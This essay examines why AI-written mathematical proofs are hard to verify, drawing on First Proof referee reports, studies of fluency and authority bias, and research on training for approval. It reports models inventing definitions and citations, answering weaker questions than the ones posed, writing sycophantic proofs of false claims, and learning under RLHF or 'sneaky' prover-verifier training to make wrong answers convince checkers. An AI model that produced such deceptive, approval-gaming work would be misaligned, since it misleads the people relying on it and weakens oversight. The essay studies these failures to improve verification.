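At least three of the rejected answers do not really address the problem. Answer 4B has long passages on trivial steps and proves only a weaker theorem, which follows from standard facts. Answer 10D is about whether certain algebras are "properly proximal", a technical property, but its definition of the term is made up, and the paper it cites in support was written before anyone had defined the concept for algebras this general. One referee concluded that the strategy was unrelated to the problem. Checking whether each line follows from the definition would not reveal this. Referees also rejected 10B, another answer to the same problem, partly because it did not answer the question posed.

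Similar substitutions had appeared in First Proof's first round, an informal trial with ten other questions in February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from each question's author on the best answers that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced in the team's own tests. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some attempts built a different function for each member, which is much easier and already well known. Only some of those attempts included an acknowledgement that this was a weaker problem.

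Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution and whose rules are not written in terms of that distribution's formula. The best answers used a general recipe for building such a process from any formula. The construction works, but her condition excluded it. Other answers replaced her polynomials with simpler ones, for which she and two co-authors had already published a solution.

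### How the question authors found the faults

The February comments also describe how the question authors found errors, which the short June summaries mostly do not. Several authors could tell that a proof had to be wrong before finding the faulty line, or without needing to find it.

Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether surfaces made from flat pieces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed while preserving a certain geometric property. The best two answers correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, then combined these local constructions into a global one. To do so, they put the region around each corner and each edge into a standard position, without discussing whether these choices were compatible. Abouzaid writes that this made it clear in advance that there was a gap.

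In one answer, Abouzaid found the flaw after a careful reading. It was the claim that one can choose non-overlapping regions around the edges and around the corners. An edge ends at a corner, so a region around the whole edge must overlap any region around that corner. In the other answer, smoothing the edges and smoothing the corners each work alone, but smoothing the corners changes the shape of the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applies. Abouzaid thought that both proofs could be repaired, but that this would take significant computation.

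Srivastava asked whether an inequality holds for polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. ChatGPT's attempt at the general case never uses the fact that the operation in question keeps the roots real. Any valid proof must use this fact, because the inequality is false for polynomials in general. Similarly, a proof that x² − 2 has a real root must use a property of the real numbers that the fractions lack.

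Shmuel Weinberger applied a similar test to a question in topology. The machine-written proofs relied on only two properties of the spaces involved, and he pointed to a published construction with both properties that such an argument would wrongly rule out. He also identified a false lemma, under which a certain number must be zero whenever a map moves every point. His counterexample was sliding the whole real line along itself, which moves every point but gives −1.

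The decisive step in answering Nelson's question was to show that a certain integral is not zero. In its best attempt, ChatGPT tried to make the integrand constant wherever it was not zero, so that nothing could cancel. Nelson checked the smallest case and saw that the integrand typically varies there, so the plan could not work. He then went back through the proof to find the first claim that was not generally true. It was a result that ChatGPT had called standard but that, as stated, is never true.

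These mathematicians did read closely, and Abouzaid and Nelson had to in order to find the exact error. But comparing the whole argument with the problem had first given them reason to think there was an error. This evidence shows what convinced the readers but, unlike the eye-tracking studies, doesn't show the order in which they looked at the page.

They also had an advantage over most checkers, because each was judging answers to a question he had already solved and knew which step was hard. A reader without a solution can still ask whether a proof uses every assumption, or try the argument on the smallest case, but will find it harder to know which assumption ought to matter.

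### Correct proofs that are hard to check

The June reports suggest that difficulty is not a reliable warning of a flaw, because sound proofs can also be hard to follow. All three referees judged 6B mathematically correct and complete, but one still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. Another described a proof that powers through in a stream of consciousness and is routine to check but gives little insight.

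Answer 7B also passed, although its referees agreed that it did not meet publication standards. It is far too long and repeatedly uses the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees assumed, probably correctly, that the word meant a condition from the problem statement, and with that reading the proof is correct. The grade therefore depended on the referees supplying a missing definition, a kind of help that experienced readers give an author almost automatically.

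A proof's own summary can be misleading even when the proof is correct. Answer 1A passed, but one referee said its description of the strategy was misleading at best and perhaps simply false. The proof stands because the argument doesn't depend on that description, but someone who reads for the overall shape first could misunderstand it.

The quality of the exposition wasn't a dependable guide to whether a proof was sound. Referees rejected 8C even though it was lucid, but some of the best proofs in the batch were also among the best written. Referees praised 7A and 7C as close to what a mathematician would write, and graded both essentially flawless. The difference between 7B and 8C is therefore weak evidence that clear writing is a bad sign.

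Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. She also reports that the organisers had found some solutions from the February round nearly impossible to vet. Williams called grading machine-written solutions "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a theoretical computer scientist describes reading a machine-written proof. He had posed an open problem in 2015, and his colleague Ryan O'Donnell sent him a solution that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found on its first try, after running for nearly an hour. The proof was more than seven pages long and seemed well written on the surface. Although it was in his own research area, he struggled to see the intuition behind it or keep all the notation in his head.

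He and O'Donnell asked the AI to look for faults, including by checking many examples, and it found none. He came to suspect that the proof was correct, mostly because of those checks, but still decided it would be easier to prove the result himself. His proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger, though he says it helped to know which way the answer would go. His account shows that an expert can come to believe a machine-written proof without having followed it, though not how common this is.

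### What the grades cannot show

The errors described so far are only those that somebody caught. If all the referees of an answer missed a flaw, First Proof counted that answer as a pass, and the published grades would not reveal the mistake. The 17 passes may all be sound, but the data cannot give a rate of false acceptance without an independent way to tell which accepted proofs were wrong.

The conditions were also unusual. The referees knew the proofs were machine-written, they could ask each other questions to clarify the mathematics, and several of them compared the answers with the human solution. This should make errors easier to find than for someone reading alone. But according to Scientific American, they had two days for a process that typically takes a journal half a year or more.

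The closest thing to a documented false acceptance involves OpenAI, which ran an unreleased model on the first round's ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "based on feedback from experts" the company believed at least six of the attempts, including the one for problem 2, had a high chance of being correct (quoted in The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*). *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six on the day they were posted.

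On 20 February OpenAI said it now believed the attempt at problem 2 was incorrect, citing the official First Proof commentary and further analysis by the community. It also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after expert feedback, and chosen the best of several attempts.

This is an imperfect example because "a high chance of being correct" is weaker than a referee's approval, and OpenAI does not identify the error or say how closely the experts had read that proof. Still, OpenAI remained confident in an unsound proof after experts had given feedback, then lost that confidence within a week. The official commentary on Problem 2, which is Nelson's question, explains which step is key and may have shown readers where to look.

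Proofs now appear in far larger numbers than any panel of referees could handle in two days. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of preprints on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions to 63% of 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for mathematics at this level. Those 17 include only proofs that someone had managed to check and found flawed by then.

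## Why polished and formal-looking text earns trust

A person with hundreds of new proofs to check has to choose which to read closely and when to stop, and how a proof looks can affect both choices. A reader may trust a proof because it is easy to read, because it looks like rigorous mathematics, or because of the name attached to it. Researchers have tested all three influences, but mostly on tasks much simpler than checking a proof.

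### Ease of reading

People can mistake the ease of reading a text, called processing fluency, for a sign that the text is true. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements about the locations of cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Colour has no bearing on whether such statements are true, so the students seem to have treated ease of reading as evidence.

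The effect of legibility on truth judgments was small (a standardised effect size of about 0.13, where 0.2 counts as small), and it may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. After combining their results with published experiments, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

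Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and researchers have studied it far more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they see it again. A proof may state its main lemma in the introduction, the body and a closing summary, so repetition could plausibly affect its readers, though this is an extrapolation from simple statements to mathematics.

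In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) showed people additions made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. When the patterns were symmetrical, people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect sums. Easier counting can't explain this result, because it would have led people to accept fewer incorrect sums. The experiment doesn't show whether symmetry has the same effect when people have more time to answer.

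Layout can also affect accuracy when a definite rule applies. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) report four experiments in which people judged whether algebraic equations were valid. Visual cues with no mathematical meaning grouped the symbols either with or against the order of operations. For example, the wide gaps around the multiplication sign in 2+3 × 4+5 may lead a reader to calculate 5 × 9 = 45 instead of 2 + 12 + 5 = 19. People were most accurate when the visual grouping matched the mathematical one. A cleanly laid-out proof can therefore be easier to check correctly as well as easier to believe.

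### Formal appearance

After moving from pure mathematics to social science, Kimmo Eriksson came to suspect that some researchers in his new field admired mathematics they could not follow. To test this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects job seekers.

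One of the two abstracts, chosen at random for each participant, included an extra sentence. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract contained anything the symbols could refer to.

On average, the meaningless equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. The 69 participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experience of reading research didn't by itself reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

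Eriksson's explanation is that readers without mathematical training find it hard to evaluate an equation, though the experiment did not test this directly. The idea fits a study he describes by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscience experts.

This is only partly reassuring for people who check proofs. The equation was gibberish in its context, and someone with mathematical training could see that without doing any mathematics. In a flawed proof the symbols usually do mean something, and the reader has to work out whether a statement is true or follows from the previous ones. Mathematical training may protect readers much less against a plausible false lemma. A mathematician reading outside their field may also be in much the same position as Eriksson's social scientists.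 For example, the invented definition of "properly proximal" in answer 10D would look respectable to most number theorists.

Some evidence suggests that presentation influences mathematicians too. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that research mathematicians and successful undergraduates were significantly more persuaded by a picture when a passage of text described it. They suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on an image when it has been described in words. The description may also have helped readers understand the picture, so appearance may not fully explain the effect.

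### The author's standing

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran three online experiments on whether who wrote an argument affects how persuasive readers find it. In the first, 190 research-active mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments and rated how persuaded they were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each argument, the website showed the source only to a randomly chosen group of readers.

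The first argument came from a talk by Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers argued that the digits of π probably include a million sevens in a row somewhere, because they seem to behave like random digits. The second was a picture that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The third was an ordinary textbook proof, by induction, of a limit on how large the nth prime can be.

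The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by the famous mathematician George Pólya. The third, with 214 mathematicians, used the textbook proof again. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the source and then with it.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's argument about π | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
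| Littlewood's picture | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| A conventional proof | 82 → 80 | 79 → 79 | 90 → 84 |

Gowers's and Littlewood's names raised the ratings in all three experiments. Naming the source did not significantly change the ratings of the conventional proofs, even when the source was Pólya.

Rating how persuasive an argument is differs from deciding whether to accept it as a proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's earlier paper, *How persuaded are you?* (2008), identified at least five ways to interpret a question about how persuasive an argument is. In the second experiment, one mathematician gave Gowers's argument 2% because it was not rigorous enough for a journal, while another gave it 80% because they would be surprised if the claim were false. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore asked readers how persuaded they were that the claim was true, given only the information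 in the argument. The names still raised the ratings, even though readers had in effect been told to ignore them.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that an author's standing matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. The conventional proofs left readers with little doubt, so knowing who wrote them made no difference. When readers did have doubts, trusting the author could be sensible. One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence he knew of against the claim.

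The conventional proofs in these experiments took up less than a page, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence about proofs too long to check in one sitting. The researchers predict that the author's name would matter when a proof is very hard to understand or the reader doesn't want to spend much effort on it, but they did not test this. They mention a mathematician who argued that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture must be right, partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue more generally that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident because of authority or examples, and are sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

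A language model has no reputation like Littlewood's, but it can cite famous mathematicians in its proofs. Answer 4C, for example, attributes an invented theorem to Larry Guth, and a reader might accept the theorem because of his name.

### Why polish used to be good evidence

Trusting well-written mathematics made sense when people wrote all of it, because a person needs to understand a proof to explain it well. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, explains that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, who would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. A language model can produce the same quality of prose whether or not the argument works.

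Emily Riehl, another mathematician, gives a related reason in *Discussion*, a thread that Buzzard (2025) started on a forum for Lean users. She writes that in practice there is more evidence for a human proof than its text contains. Someone can often supply an argument the author left out, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. Tao adds in the same thread that mathematicians try different strategies, compare their work with earlier papers and learn from failed attempts, and that some of this influences how they write up the proof. He is mainly concerned that machine-written proofs lack this extra insight, and he accepts that they may be completely correct. But without that insight, readers also lose a clue to how carefully someone has tested the argument.

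Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the clue is worth. For a polished manuscript it gives:

P(correct | polished) = P(polished | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(polished)

The left side is the probability that a polished manuscript is correct. The right side contains the share of correct manuscripts that are polished, the share of all manuscripts that are correct, and the share of all manuscripts that are polished.

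Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all manuscripts are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones are polished. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, 400 are polished and correct, and 100 are polished and wrong. A reader who notices that a manuscript is polished can therefore raise their estimate of the probability that it is correct from 50% to 80% (400/500).

Now suppose language models write the manuscripts, and 98% of the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones are polished. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, half of them correct, 490 are polished and correct, and 475 are polished and wrong. A polished manuscript then has a 490/965, or about 51%, chance of being correct, so polish is almost no evidence of correctness. A reader who accepts every polished manuscript would now accept 475 wrong ones, up from 100.

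Polish is evidence of correctness only to the extent that it is more common among correct manuscripts than among wrong ones. It is four times as common in the first case but only about 1.03 times as common in the second. Better writing alone can cause this drop, even if the mathematics gets no worse.

Better mathematics doesn't restore the signal either. Suppose 90% of machine-written proofs are correct, with the same 98% and 95% shares. A polished proof is then about 90% likely to be correct, as it was before the reader looked at the writing. A reader who still relies on the old shares of 80% and 20% will put the figure at 97% and expect about one polished proof in 37 to be wrong, when nearly one in ten is. Live Science's article begins with a test of an OpenAI model from 2025, and later systems are much more accurate, but Tao's point about the signal does not depend on how often a model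 is wrong.

Readers may be able to unlearn the association between ease of reading and truth. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015) reports experiments in which participants learned to associate ease of reading with falsehood instead. This reversal was harder when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. A mathematician who wrongly accepts a polished proof may get no such training, because they may never find out that it was wrong.

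### Errors that experts don't expect

Experienced readers also save effort by knowing where authors tend to go wrong. This shortcut can fail even if they ignore the quality of the prose.

After First Proof's February round, Mohammed Abouzaid said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the team had learned how difficult it can be to check the answers. One's reaction to some of the mistakes, he said, was almost "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" When an author uses advanced terms correctly, a reader usually assumes that the author also understands the basics, and stops checking them. For example, one answer to Abouzaid's own question made an impossible choice of non-overlapping regions, and a reader might not think to check something so simple in the middle of an advanced argument.

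In the same Scientific American article, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, compared the models with students. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors," he said, while the models "are not very honest". According to the article, the models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, and make crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where a reader can easily miss them.

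A confused student often writes a confused passage, which helps a checker see where to look for mistakes. A model's error may be in a passage that reads as smoothly as the rest of the proof.

Another invented example shows how looking in the wrong place lets errors through. Suppose a checker reads the new ideas in a proof carefully and catches 90% of the errors there, but skims the routine calculations and citations and catches only 30% of the errors in them. If 80% of the errors are in the new ideas, the checker catches 78% of all errors. If only 20% are, the checker catches 42% with the same skill and effort.

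The June results from First Proof complicate this picture, because many of the flaws were at the hard step, where an expert would naturally look. But the expert would often have found a citation there. A human author who gives a proposition number has usually opened the paper, so readers are used to accepting such references. In 5C, a reader who opened the paper would still have had to notice the missing "almost". Experts may therefore look in the right place and still be unprepared for the kind of error there.

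### How far this applies to experts

The experiments on fluency give only limited evidence that polish misleads expert checkers. Most used lay readers, quick decisions or trivial statements, and none gave mathematicians the same unsound proof in a polished and a clumsy version. Someone who has four seconds to judge a claim about Chilean cities, and knows nothing about them, has little to go on except how the sentence feels, whereas a mathematician can test a lemma on examples. The eye-movement studies also suggest that mathematicians work harder at the steps that need a reason.

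Some evidence suggests that experts can resist these effects. Eriksson's mathematically trained readers did not give higher ratings for the meaningless equation, and the mathematicians in the authority experiments rated proofs about the same with or without a famous name. First Proof's referees rejected the clearly written 8C and accepted the badly written 7B, but unlike a mathematician reading alone, they had instructions to overlook bad writing and colleagues to consult.

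If readers mistake polish for soundness, they should also reject sound proofs that are badly written, so such proofs are a useful test. In Inglis and Alcock's study, one of the mathematicians who rejected argument 2 complained about its order and lack of explanation, which hints at this effect. But that mathematician may have been judging the argument incomplete, so the complaint is not clear evidence of a bias against bad writing.

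The correct but badly written answers in First Proof also show that the invented shares of 98% and 95% are too neat. If clumsy writing were common in correct machine-written proofs and rare in wrong ones, polish would count slightly against a proof. For example, if 70% of correct proofs and 90% of wrong ones were polished, a polished proof would have about a 44% chance of being correct, down from 50%. Ten problems are too few to tell whether polish is more common among correct proofs or wrong ones.

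Misplaced emphasis may still be a sign of a bad proof. Tao's terrible mathematician emphasises the wrong things, and so does a proof that is meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hard one. A reader can notice this even when the sentences are smooth. How useful the sign is depends on how often correct machine-written proofs have the same uneven detail, which the short referee summaries don't show.

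A proof can also be hard to follow as a whole even when each sentence is easy to read. The theoretical computer scientist who ended up writing his own proof had this trouble with ChatGPT's. If Inglis and Mejia-Ramos are right that outside cues matter most when a reader is still uncertain, polish should influence experts most on proofs like this, because they can't settle the matter by understanding the argument and every sentence they look at seems fine.

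## How training and selection for approval favour errors that reviewers miss

Convincing text can surround a flaw even when nobody planned to mislead the reader. Developers often train language models on judgements of their answers, and people choose which machine-written proofs to publish. In both cases, the checker's mistakes affect which errors remain.

A model writes many arguments, some sound and some not, and a fallible checker, either a person or a program, approves some of them. People then see the approved arguments, or further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The checker has filtered out most of the errors it can recognise, so the errors left in the approved arguments are mostly ones it tends to miss.

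### What a fallible checker lets through

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 270 correct proofs and 140 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted proofs are correct. If training leads the checker to accept 40% of the wrong proofs and changes nothing else, the checker accepts 280 wrong proofs, and only about 49% of the accepted proofs are correct.

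Training on a checker's approvals can increase false acceptance even if the checker remains just as good at spotting each kind of error. Suppose two-thirds of wrong proofs contain an obvious error, which the checker misses 5% of the time, and the rest contain only a subtle one, which the checker misses half the time. The checker then accepts 20% of wrong proofs, and five out of six of those accepted have only a subtle error. If training on these approvals raises the share of wrong proofs with only a subtle error from one-third to about 78%, the checker will accept 40% of wrong proofs.

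Selecting among a model's attempts can also mislead readers, even if the model wasn't trained for approval. If a model can't prove a claim, but each wrong attempt has a 20% chance of passing a check, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The reader sees only the attempt that passed. This can happen when a harness redrafts a proof until an internal check approves it, or when a person picks the best of several attempts, as OpenAI's staff sometimes did in First Proof's February round.

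The table extends these invented numbers to a model that also gets better at mathematics and to a stricter checker.

| Situation | Proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct | Chance that one of ten wrong attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% | 89% |
| Errors become harder to spot | 30% | 90% | 40% | 49% | 99% |
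| The mathematics improves too | 60% | 90% | 40% | 77% | 99% |
| Stricter checker | 30% | 60% | 2% | 93% | 18% |

In the third row, accepted proofs are more reliable than at the start, even though the checker accepts wrong proofs at twice the rate. A rise in the share of correct proofs from 30% to about 46% is enough to offset that doubling. Improving models can therefore make a reader's approvals more accurate while making the reader worse at catching the remaining errors.

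The ten-attempt figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent. If every attempt contains the same flaw and the checker always reacts to it the same way, ten attempts have no better chance of passing than one. A checker who sees all ten together may also notice that they contradict each other. The biggest assumption is that training on approval raises false acceptance, which only experiments can test.

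### Does training on approval mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

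In one task, a language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the other, the model wrote computer programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

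Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the story questions. One learned from people's ratings of arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests. In all three settings, approval rose while correctness hardly improved.

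| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance figures cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

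Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer about a story might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's full set and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

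These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. According to the language model GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not check whether an argument was true.

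When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model in roughly its original form, the trained model learned to give the same answer almost every time, either A or B. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the original result also seems to have depended on other details of the setup.

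Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. They had not mentioned this in their paper.

The failed replication is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They did not rerun the programming task, but they found that training had cut off about a third of its problem descriptions and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They object that this experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

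The size of the effect on the story questions is therefore not a reliable guide to other cases. But the dispute does suggest that selection for approval is most dangerous when checkers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, since being right then does less to win approval. A reward model without the story could judge only the argument, like a referee who never opens the paper that a proof cites at its hard step. Training against such a referee would reward a merely plausible citation as much as a real one.

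### Easier to read but not easier to check

A clear proof can still be hard to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability as requiring that the checker accept the correct solutions that a helpful model writes and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write to fool it. A reader can judge how readable a solution is by looking at it, but to know whether it is checkable, they also need to know how convincing a wrong solution in the same style could be.

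The researchers, then at OpenAI, used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was "helpful", and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was "sneaky". Over several rounds, the verifier learned from the prover's earlier attempts, and the prover learned to convince the improved verifier. People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

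The helpful solutions became more accurate over successive rounds, and people judged them faster and more reliably. People got worse at judging the sneaky ones, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They also asked GPT-4 to rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average score rose while the worst portion of each solution still scored very low, which means the text around the flaw had improved.

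One of the flaws was a mistake in turning words into equations. In an invented example, Anna has 16 apples, 4 more than twice as many as Ben has. The right equation is 16 = 2b + 4, so Ben has 6. A solution might instead start with 16 = 2(b + 4), divide by 2 to get 8 = b + 4, and conclude that b = 4. The algebra is correct, and the answer is a plausible whole number. Explaining the division at greater length would make the solution easier to read, but wouldn't help anyone notice that the first equation doesn't match the problem.

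Removing errors can make a wrong proof more likely to pass. Suppose a proof has ten flaws and a reader has a 30% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The reader will notice at least one about 97% of the time. If a revision removes nine of the flaws, the proof is still wrong, but the chance that the reader notices no flaw and accepts it rises from about 3% to 70%.

In the sneaky role, the prover was asked for wrong solutions, so its results don't show what happens when training rewards only approval. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of solutions were correct. As the verifier learned from these failures, the prover generally took more training to fall below 20%, and with some verifiers it never did in 8,000 training steps. Rewarding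 approval from a weak checker can therefore make accuracy collapse, but training the checker on its mistakes can help prevent this. The researchers found no good evidence that this kind of training made solutions easier for people to judge.

Making solutions checkable also lowered accuracy, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports an experiment along these lines, in which a second model learned to translate a fixed solver's solutions into a form that is easier to verify, without reducing accuracy. How much this helps human readers has not yet been measured precisely. The translation also has to preserve any error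 in the original, since making a wrong solution sound better would make it harder for readers to check.

### Proofs of false statements

If the statement to be proved is false, it has no correct proof, so any proof that reviewers accept contains an error. This can happen when a user miscopies a theorem or asks a model to prove a conjecture that turns out to be false.

*BrokenMath* (2025) introduces a benchmark for sycophancy, which it describes as a model going along with a user's mistake and supplying a "convincing but flawed proof" instead of pointing the mistake out. The researchers used a language model to change theorems from advanced competitions into false but plausible statements, and had an expert check the results. They argue that earlier tests used problems that were too simple and so probably underestimated how often models do this.

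A small change to a true theorem shows how convincing such a proof can be. Take the earlier theorem that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p above 3, replace "prime" with "odd number" and call the number n. An argument for the new claim might go like this:

1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), a product of two consecutive even numbers.
2. One of those two numbers is divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8.
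3. One of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3.
4. So the product (n − 1)(n + 1) is divisible by 3 as well, and therefore by 24.

The claim is false, because 9² − 1 = 80. The argument fails at line 4, since the number divisible by 3 might be n itself. This can't happen when n is a prime above 3, so adding a few words to line 4 gives a correct proof of the original theorem. A reader who knows that proof could easily supply the missing words from memory. Testing the claim only on 5 and 7 wouldn't reveal the error.

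Models can also end up trying to prove something false without a misleading question, as answer 1D did in First Proof's second batch.

### Prompts that discourage abstention

A model that has no full proof can say so, which avoids the risk of reviewers accepting a wrong one. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof's second batch discouraged this by instructing the model not to return without a complete proof. The prompt also called for carefully stated lemmas and theorems, the standards of rigour found in published mathematics, and either a complete proof or a careful citation for any intermediate statement.

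Instructions about a proof's form are reasonable if the model can find a proof. If it can't, an unsound proof may follow them more closely than an honest partial answer would. Allowing citations in place of proofs also lets the model skip the hard step, unless someone looks up the citations.

Abouzaid and colleagues list wrong or unsupported citations in six of ChatGPT's ten answers, compared with two from each of the other systems. This is only weak evidence that the prompt encouraged bad citations, because the academic teams' harnesses tried to check their citations, and the organisers used the same prompt for all ten of ChatGPT's problems, so there are no ChatGPT answers without it to compare.

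### When the reward is harder to fool

Selection favours whatever the checker accepts, so a better checker can push a model towards sound arguments. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained for approval. This comparison comes from the experiments that Chandna and colleagues criticise, but it agrees with their finding that accuracy improved when training had the necessary information.

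A proof assistant is a particularly strict checker. If the reward depends on a formal proof passing, an argument with a missing step earns nothing, however well it reads. Repeated attempts to prove a false statement should all fail unless the software has a bug or the formal statement differs from the intended one. But the reward covers only the formal proof, so if the model also writes a prose explanation, training may do nothing to keep that explanation accurate.

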